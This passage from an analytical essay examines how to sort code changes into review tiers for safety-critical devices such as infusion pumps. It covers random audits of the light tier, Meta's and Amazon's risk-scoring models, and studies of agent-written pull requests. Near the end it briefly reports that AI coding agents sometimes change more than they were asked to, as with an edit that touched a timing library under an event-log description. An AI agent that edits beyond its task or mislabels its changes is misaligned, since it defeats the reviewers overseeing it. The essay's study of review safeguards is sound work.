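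The team could avoid sorting mistakes by reviewing all 1,000 changes closely. This would cut the expected number of escaped defects from 0.27 to 0.20. At the earlier figures for the most serious code (9.2 hours per reader at $150 an hour), having two readers review each of the extra 900 changes would take about 16,600 hours in total and cost $2.5 million. If later safeguards catch half of the escaped defects and each of the rest does $100 million of harm, the extra reviews would prevent $3.5 million of expected harm.

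So for code this dangerous, finding 90% of the dangerous changes isn't enough to justify a light tier. If the team found 95%, only one dangerous change would be wrongly placed in the light tier, the extra reviews would prevent $1.75 million in losses, and the light tier would be worth having. Isolating the critical code may be the cheapest way to reach 95%, because it leaves fewer dangerous changes to find.

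### Auditing the light tier

The team can estimate how many dangerous changes it has misplaced in the light tier by picking changes from that tier at random and having an expert trace what each one could affect. If 1% of the sample turns out to be dangerous, about 1% of the tier probably is too. The sample has to be random because the team can't infer much about the rest of the tier from changes that somebody already finds suspicious.

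Small audits will probably miss mistakes this rare. In the example, two of the 900 light-tier changes are dangerous, and an audit of 100 has a 79% chance of finding neither. The formula for failure-free testing also applies here. If the team audits about 3/r changes and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous changes is below r. The table assumes the team audits 90 of 900 light-tier changes a month.

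| To rule out that sorting finds only | Misplaced per 900 | Clean audits needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of dangerous changes | 10 | 270 | 3 months |
| 80% | 4 | 674 | 7.5 months |
| 90% | 2 | 1,348 | 15 months |

A team can therefore find out within a few months that its sorting is badly wrong, but it needs more than a year to show that the sorting is good. Measuring a rate of 1 in 450 to within about half its value takes roughly 7,000 audits, which few pump manufacturers could manage.

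Auditors also miss dangerous changes. If they recognise only 80% of them, the team needs 25% more audits. Including some changes already known to be dangerous may help keep auditors alert, as with planted faults in code review. When an auditor finds a misplaced change, the team should look for others like it. If the sorting rule put one edit to a shared library in the light tier, it has probably put others there.

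### Automated risk scores

Meta has published the most evidence on predicting which changes will cause trouble. It used to have experts list risky parts of the code, and it blocked changes to those parts at busy times. Abreu, Murali and colleagues explain in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) that the list needed constant updating and blocked even edits to comments. Meta replaced it with a statistical model based on about a dozen features, such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them and whether they belonged to a critical service. The researchers then trained language models on past changes and tested both these and the statistical model on historical data.

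| Share of changes held back | Severe incidents caught by the statistical model | By the best language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

Even the best model would have to hold back half of all changes to catch roughly the 90% assumed in the example above. Adams and colleagues mention catching 60% by flagging 10%, but only to illustrate how the score works.

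Harmful changes are hard to pick out in advance mainly because they are rare. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) put the share that cause outages at about two in 1,000, or 20 in 10,000. Holding back the 1,000 rated riskiest out of 10,000 would catch eight or nine of those 20, so developers would see about 120 warnings for each harmful change caught.

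Liu and colleagues tried to make the warnings more useful by highlighting the parts of a change that most influenced the score. The top two highlighted blocks contained about a quarter of the changed lines. In 54% of cases, they covered the lines that caused the outage. Reading those blocks first is sensible, but a reviewer who read only those would miss the cause nearly half the time.

Amazon's results look better. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) reports a model that found 83% of risky changes on average across data from Prime Video and a public collection. The reported scores imply that about four in five of its warnings were correct. That would be very hard to achieve if only two changes in 1,000 were risky, so the test data probably contained a much higher share of risky changes.

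All these models learn from past incidents. Meta has had many, but a pacemaker manufacturer should have almost none, and its first fatal defect may look nothing like its earlier minor ones. A safety team can still use a high score to move a change up a review tier, but it shouldn't let a low score override a trace that links the change to the pacing code.

### Whether AI-written changes are harder to sort

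Changes are harder to trace when they are larger or include more unrelated files. In public projects, agents change slightly fewer files than people do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 agent-written pull requests with 6,135 human-written ones and found a median of three files changed for agents and four for humans. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents changed fewer files, though the difference was negligible.

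Adams and colleagues report a different pattern at Meta, where the amount of code in each change submitted by a person more than doubled in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The difference may be that people give agents small, well-defined jobs in public projects and bigger ones at work. Size may not help much in sorting changes by risk anyway. Kurup found that the number of lines added or deleted predicted risk poorly, and that the complexity of the code predicted it much better.

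There is less evidence about how often agents edit unrelated files. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, but Farrag found no robust difference between agent-written and human-written changes. The study shows that reviewers of both have to look beyond the changed lines, but it doesn't show how often agents edit unrelated files. Developers did tell Wu and colleagues that agents sometimes change more than they were asked to.

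This is a serious problem only for a team that sorts changes by their descriptions. The edit to the pump's timing library was supposed to be about the event log, so anyone sorting by title would have put it in the light review tier. A tool can instead list the files and functions that changed, look up what depends on them, and repeat the check each time the agent revises its work. Such a tool would have sent the timing library edit to an expert whether a person or an agent had written it.
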